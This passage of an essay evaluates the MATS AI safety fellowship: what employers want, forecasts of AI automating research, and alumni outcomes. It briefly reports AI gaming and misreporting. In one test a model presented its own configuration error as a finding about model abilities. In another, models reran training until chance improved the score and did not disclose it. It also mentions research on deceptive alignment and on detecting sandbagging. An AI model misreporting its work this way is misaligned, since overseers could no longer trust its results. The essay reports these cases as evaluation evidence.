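The authors answered that managers could make up a small part of a cohort even if each were worth several other hires, since each one supervises many people. That is a good answer, because the value of one more manager doesn't determine how many are needed. They also called research engineer "a pretty Iterator-specced role" and thought that scholars working on evaluations or AI control could later do it well.

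Counting research engineers as Iterators answers the complaint, but it makes the category broad enough to include both Olah, who set the direction of a subfield, and an engineer who builds tools for someone else's experiment. A survey showing that employers want Iterators therefore cannot settle whether MATS should train leads or contributors.

### Too few supervisors

MATS repeated the exercise in late 2025, when John Teichman interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. Technical organisations still strongly preferred Iterators. But their main difficulty was a shortage of senior people to supervise juniors, so they tried to hire people who needed very little supervision. These were typically experienced researchers who could set an agenda and contribute straight away. The best evidence that a candidate could do this was direct experience of working with them, or a strong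 reference from a trusted colleague who had worked with them.

Because of this shortage, an employer with a hundred experiments to run may still turn down a capable experimenter if nobody has time to tell that person which to run first. In his interview with Cognitive Revolution, Kidd said that Anthropic's alignment science team was tripling in size every year and that one person there had 18 direct reports. He said such teams were limited by how many people they could find who could quickly become research leads and managers. This is the best evidence from employers for MATS's aim, although working without supervision is a lower standard than setting an agenda.

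Some interviewees told Teichman they wanted longer evaluations because a three-month fellowship was often too short to distinguish independent researchers from people who execute well only under close supervision. Others suggested four-week work trials, which would let them screen four or five times as many candidates but produce less research. Four weeks might be enough to identify a good experimenter, but would leave almost no time for anyone to learn to lead.

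The interviews also cast doubt on the case for training engineers to build the results of safety research into products. The leading AI companies separate this work from the research itself. They rely heavily on their own engineers for it, because those engineers already know the systems and usually have years of industry experience. An outside programme would struggle to prepare people for those jobs. Interviewees still wanted fellows to practise on large shared codebases, which would help them in research roles too.

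Teichman thought that training people to set research agendas might have a higher expected value for the field than training more people to work on existing ones, even though employers were asking for the latter. He called his study a synthesis of impressions and did not report how many people expressed each view.

A later review, *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), estimated that 2,000 to 2,500 people would complete technical research fellowships in 2026, while senior researchers who could mentor them remained scarce. Research managers were especially hard to find, and the review noted that a great one need not be a great researcher. It found anecdotes about a shortage of leaders and founders but no systematic data to confirm or refute it. The review draws heavily on Teichman's study, so it adds only a little independent support.

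### If AI takes over the execution

Most of the technical organisations Teichman interviewed expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI did more of the daily experimental work. Organisations also expected to need fewer junior people for technical execution within two to five years. They had already noticed that senior engineers got much more out of AI tools than juniors did. The seniors recognised and corrected badly designed code, while juniors often accepted it, leaving code that needed rewriting.

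Kidd agreed that AI would reduce the value of technical skill, but he expected Amplifiers to become the most sought-after within a year or two, because managing AI systems would matter more. The two forecasts came from the same organisation at about the same time, but they would justify training different people. In 2024, interviewees' predictions about future needs had also been mixed.

By late 2026 there was better evidence on what AI could do. Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, tested leading models on its own staff's work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65 percent of the criteria Epoch would apply to an employee. The models did better on clearly defined tasks such as coding and data analysis than on tasks that required judgement. They could suggest promising research directions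 but struggled to turn them into experiments someone could run.

In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the tested models' output limit too low, so 22 percent of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. An experienced Iterator should catch a mistake like that before anyone builds on the result.

Three weeks later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met Epoch's standard for employees on any task. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to identify the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. But Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent. If Epoch graded both rounds the same way, the top score had risen 17 points in less than a month.

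These results support the forecast that research judgement will stay scarce for a while. Support for the forecast that AI will take over execution is more mixed. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test that gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of GPU time each to invent a training method as good as a published human one they had never seen. Sol achieved 15 percent of the published method's gains, after an adjustment for its slower training, and Fable 5 achieved none. Both models reran nearly identical training until chance produced a better score, and neither properly disclosed this.

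Newer models that seemed to have memorised the published method also fell short of it, and Owen and Bye concluded that carrying out ideas, as well as having them, was still a bottleneck. Fable 5.1 began to implement the method but gave up after several negative experiments. That was partly a failure of judgement, since deciding when to stop is part of what MATS means by research taste. The test covers only one task, though, and Owen and Bye stressed how fast the models were improving. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reached a similar view about the pace and warned that these capabilities were becoming harder to measure.

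AI models can write much of an experiment's code, but for now people have to work out whether the result is real and what to do next. Someone who has never run experiments will find that hard, so training in execution keeps some of its value even for people who want to lead. When a reader asked Teichman how well the 2024 study had held up, he said labs still wanted Iterators but were starting to look for a cross between a Connector and an Iterator, or at least Iterators with "extreme research taste".

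A fellow who starts at MATS in January 2027 and takes the longest extension will be looking for a job in spring 2028, a few months after the end of the two-year period that Teichman's interviewees had in mind. If they were right, a fellow who spends that time only getting faster at running other people's experiments will be competing with AI at the work AI does best.

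## What MATS alumni went on to do

If MATS trains research leads, some of its alumni should by now be setting agendas, directing other researchers, founding research groups or mentoring. MATS mostly reports whether alumni work in AI safety and how many papers they have helped to write, which does not show whether they lead research or contribute to projects led by others.

Papers written during the programme can understate or overstate a scholar's ability to lead research. MATS staff said of the summer 2023 cohort that they expected more impact from scholars' later careers than from their research during the programme. Some mentors put less emphasis on output and told scholars to change direction often to develop their research taste. Those scholars could leave with better judgement but nothing to publish. A reader raised the opposite case, in which a scholar does good work on a ready-made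 project from their mentor.

### What mentors expected of one cohort

Rocket and colleagues asked mentors in the winter 2023–24 programme what their scholars could achieve and got answers for 56 of the 63. Mentors thought 77 percent could write a first-author paper at a top conference, 41 percent could get a job offer from an AI company's safety team, and 16 percent could found a new AI safety research organisation.

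The 16 percent, about nine people, is the figure closest to MATS's aim of training research leads. But it isn't an estimate of how many scholars could become leads, since someone who could not run an organisation might still direct a team inside one.

All three figures are mentors' judgements of scholars' potential. The mentors had worked with most of these scholars for about ten weeks, and employers later told MATS that three months is often too short to identify an independent researcher.

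### The 2024 alumni survey

In the first half of 2024, MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes, which ran from winter 2021–22 to summer 2023. It got 72 replies, a response rate of 46 percent. Of those who replied, 49 percent were working or interning on alignment or on control, which means limiting the harm an AI system could do even if it has bad aims. Another 29 percent were doing alignment research independently.

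One respondent worked on making AI more capable. Two more alumni who did such work replied too late to be counted in the statistics. MATS listed the jobs of all three, one of which was on Anthropic's pretraining team.

Since starting MATS, 68 percent of respondents had published alignment research. The most common kind of publication, at 45 percent, was a post on LessWrong, an online forum. Such a post can be very good research, but nobody has to review it before it is published.

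MATS adds the two employment figures and reports that 78 percent of respondents (56 people) were doing alignment work. The response rate of 46 percent implies about 157 alumni, so about 85 did not reply. The share among all alumni could be anywhere from 36 percent (56 of 157), if none of those 85 were doing alignment work, to 90 percent (141 of 157), if all of them were.

Neither extreme is likely, but the true share was probably below 78 percent, because people who have left a field have less reason to answer a survey about it. MATS said it was also looking up where each alum worked, which would avoid most of this problem.

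"Independent" is the hardest answer to interpret, because it could come from someone who turned down jobs to pursue their own agenda or from someone living on a small grant between applications. When MATS asked about career plans, one respondent had about ten project ideas to pursue independently. Another had been applying for AI safety positions for years and found short-term grants too stressful to rely on.

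Choosing research questions is part of a research lead's job. Independent researchers might also choose their own, but they may do so only because nobody has hired them, and they may have no team to direct and no one to point out a bad idea. One respondent described independent research as "incredibly grueling and lonesome".

### After the extension

The extension phase should do the most to train research leads, because mentors step back and scholars run more of the work themselves. In 2024 it lasted four months. MATS accepted 36 of the 50 scholars who applied, all from the winter 2023–24 cohort. About three quarters finished and published their research in some form. Scholars valued the autonomy, but many also described the extension as a time to finish experiments they had started in the main phase.

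By December 2024, about five months after the extension ended, MATS had heard from 18 of the 36. Six were doing independent research, four were pursuing doctorates and three had no job. One had co-founded a safety organisation, Decode Research. MATS gives two different figures for how many were working at established organisations, one equivalent to one person and the other to three.

Nearly all of the 16 scholars who answered a survey at the end of the extension had wanted to join an existing organisation, as their first or second choice. Several were instead doing independent research while they looked for permanent jobs. MATS found no clear case of someone who planned to join a frontier AI company and did so, though one person took a technical job outside safety at one.

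Mentors had thought that 41 percent of this cohort could get an offer from a company's safety team, but hardly any of the 18 seem to have had one by December. This doesn't refute the forecast, because five months is a short time, half the group is missing, and anyone who went straight from the main phase into a job would not have been in the extension.

The scholars mostly worried about technical readiness, including top companies' demands for three to five years of engineering experience. If they were right, more practice at carrying out research would have helped them get hired sooner than more practice at choosing what to research.

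### Later counts

In 2025 MATS reported that 80 percent of alumni who had graduated before that year were working on AI safety or security, and that 10 percent had co-founded start-ups in the field that were still active. MATS repeated both figures in a 2026 recruitment notice. It gave about the same shares when advertising the summer 2026 cohort, but for alumni in general rather than only those who had graduated before 2025.

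The share had fallen to 75 percent by September 2026, according to MATS's *Advance your career in AI alignment & security*. This may only be because the count now includes recent graduates who are still looking for work.

MATS doesn't define "working in AI safety" alongside these figures, so an operations manager, a doctoral student and the head of a laboratory could all qualify. The 10 percent who co-founded something is more informative. It's not far from the 16 percent whom mentors had thought capable of founding a research organisation, but the two figures cover different things. MATS's list of start-ups includes commercial companies such as Atla AI and Leap Labs, and one co-founder may set the research agenda while another runs the business. The count also leaves out alumni who lead teams in organisations that other people founded.

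Christopher Clay compiled an independent dataset of 647 people from nine fellowships, including 218 from MATS, and described it in *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*. The share he found still in AI safety was very similar to the share MATS reports. He estimated that about 30 of the 647 worked at frontier AI companies outside teams explicitly devoted to safety.

However, Clay had no formal definition of AI safety work. He extracted the data with AI tools, judged each case by eye, and told readers to treat the results as a rough guide. His dataset covers only people who mention their fellowship on LinkedIn, and those who have left the field may be less likely to mention it. The dataset therefore supports MATS's figure only weakly, and it doesn't record who leads research.

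### Alumni who lead

Individual careers are better evidence that MATS alumni can become research leads, although most published accounts are testimonials that MATS or its funders selected.

Marius Hobbhahn is the clearest example of a MATS alumnus who became a research lead. According to *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, someone handed him the book *Superintelligence* in his first week of university in 2015. He later began a doctorate in machine learning to prepare for safety research, and in 2022 started doing that research on the side with a grant. He paused the doctorate and joined MATS in early 2023, under Evan Hubinger. There he concluded that the biggest problem was deceptive alignment, in which an AI system only pretends to share its developers' aims, and that nobody was building tests for it. He founded Apollo Research to build them, and has since mentored for MATS.

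Hobbhahn says Apollo would not exist without MATS, which gave him time to develop an agenda and a place to find his first team members. He told MATS that founders need to know and trust each other, and that the programme let him see how other people's research progressed before committing to work with them. He also credits his earlier grant, Hubinger's support, other people in the Bay Area who urged him to try, and the philanthropists who provided Apollo's starting capital. MATS seems to have helped someone who could already do research choose a direction and find colleagues.

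Other alumni may have gained in the same way. In the 2024 survey, 82 percent of respondents told MATS that their peers were the most valuable part of the programme or a significant part of its value, compared with 72 percent for mentorship. 63 percent had met a research collaborator there.

Jesse Hoogland also worked under Hubinger, and now directs Timaeus. During MATS he became interested in how AI systems develop as they are trained. He then helped organise two conferences that led to a new agenda, developmental interpretability, which studies how a network's internal structure forms. Hoogland is more cautious than Hobbhahn about the difference this made. He thinks something like the agenda would probably have appeared anyway, but says "we probably accelerated it by more than a year".

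Other alumni have taken leading roles without founding a research organisation. Joseph Bloom, from the winter 2023–24 cohort, heads model transparency at the UK government's AI Security Institute, where his team has published work on detecting models that deliberately underperform in tests. Nina Panickssery's work at MATS led to a prize-winning paper on steering a language model's behaviour. She joined Anthropic as a research scientist and has since mentored several cohorts at MATS and another programme.

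Thomas Larsen took part in MATS twice and estimated that he learned alignment more than three times as fast there as he would have alone. He continued his research at MIRI, then left to found an advocacy group, the Center for AI Policy, so his leadership has been partly outside research.

MATS also says that its fellows have "helped develop" a dozen or so research agendas. The list shows that fellows worked on new ideas, but it doesn't show whose ideas they were. Hoogland helped to start one of the agendas, developmental interpretability. Another is conditioning predictive models, which explores how to safely use AI systems that only make predictions. The MATS fellow Johannes Treutlein co-authored the main paper on it, but his mentor, Hubinger, was a lead author. Treutlein later published a follow-up and now works on alignment at Anthropic.

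### Would they have got there anyway?

MATS selects for people who are likely to succeed. Rocket and colleagues wrote that they would rather risk rejecting a strong participant than admit a weak one, because they expected a few scholars to account for most of the programme's impact. One MATS author thought it plausible that the top one to five scholars in a cohort accounted for most of the impact.

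Kidd told Cognitive Revolution that people who arrive with research experience do much better on average. In Clay's dataset, 15 percent of MATS fellows had done another fellowship before MATS, and only 7 percent did one afterwards.

MATS would probably have an impressive list of alumni even if it taught them very little. Finding out what the program adds would require comparing its fellows with similar people who did not take part.

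Nobody has published such a comparison. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (Thomas-Walters, 2026) audited 17 programmes, including MATS, and found that none had published a comparison group or followed up its rejected applicants. Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist new to AI safety, considered MATS one of the most transparent of the 17. It was one of only two to publish a response rate for its alumni survey.

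Thomas-Walters was most struck by that survey's finding that 30 percent of alumni would have come to MATS without a stipend. Thomas-Walters argued in the audit that people that motivated would probably have found their way into alignment research anyway, so MATS may be mistaking the quality of its intake for the effect of its training. This is a reasonable worry, but the finding is weak evidence for it because the question was only about the stipend. An unpaid fellow would still have had a mentor, colleagues, housing and an office, and someone might come unpaid because they could not get a mentor any other way.

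In MATS's 2024 alumni survey, 78 percent said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the programme. That figure combines the two answers, so it doesn't show how many said "probably". Some said MATS had brought publication forward, 10 percent by more than six months and 14 percent by one to six months.

A few alumni thought they had lost something by doing MATS. A former machine learning engineer said they would plausibly have become a better engineer by staying in their old job, where the technical problems were harder. Another respondent said they would probably not have gone into technical research without MATS, and was unsure whether that was good. But alumni can only guess what would have happened otherwise, and people tend to think well of a programme that selected them.

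Replying to the audit, Kidd said that MATS's main goal is to get talented people into AI safety careers as fast as possible, and that MATS doesn't need to be the only reason they are hired. He added that people who could get a good safety job right away would presumably take it. He also said that Coefficient Giving had investigated MATS's impact in detail several times but hadn't published the results, and that MATS was working on its own updated analysis.

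Thomas-Walters raised a second problem, that a graduate who gets a job may displace someone equally good. The field then gains little, even if the graduate would never have got there without MATS. This applies less to founders. If Hobbhahn is right about Apollo, its jobs would not otherwise have existed, although its funders might have backed something else. MATS therefore probably adds more by producing a founder than by filling a vacancy that many others could fill.

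Thomas-Walters proposed measuring a programme's effect by comparing applicants who narrowly got in with those who narrowly missed. If the two groups were about equally promising when they applied, a later gap between their careers would probably be due to the programme. This wouldn't require randomising admissions, and organisers already hold the application scores, while much of the other data needed is public. Kidd objected to randomising because mentors are volunteers who want to choose their own fellows, and because he thinks there may be only a few years left before AI matches human abilities. A retrospective comparison would avoid both problems.

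Thomas-Walters suggested checking who was working full-time on AI safety 18 months after the admission decision, but this would not distinguish research leads from contributors. To identify leads, a study would have to record who chose the research questions and who directed other people.

A study would also need far more people. Suppose MATS doubled the chance that a borderline applicant founds an organisation, from 5 to 10 percent. By the usual statistical standards, the study would need about 430 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the increase. Only 631 people have taken part in MATS since it began, and most were probably not borderline applicants. Thomas-Walters recommended pooling data across programmes, but that would provide less information about MATS in particular.

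Studying borderline applicants also leaves out the few exceptional fellows who may account for most of the impact. Thomas-Walters answered that the strongest applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help, so a programme may make the most difference to borderline applicants.

Hobbhahn's career doesn't fit that argument well. He would very likely have become a safety researcher without MATS, since he already had a grant to do the work, but he is sure that Apollo would not have existed without it. For people like him, it may be more useful to ask whether the organisation would have started anyway, and to put that question to co-founders, early funders and the colleagues they nearly worked with instead.
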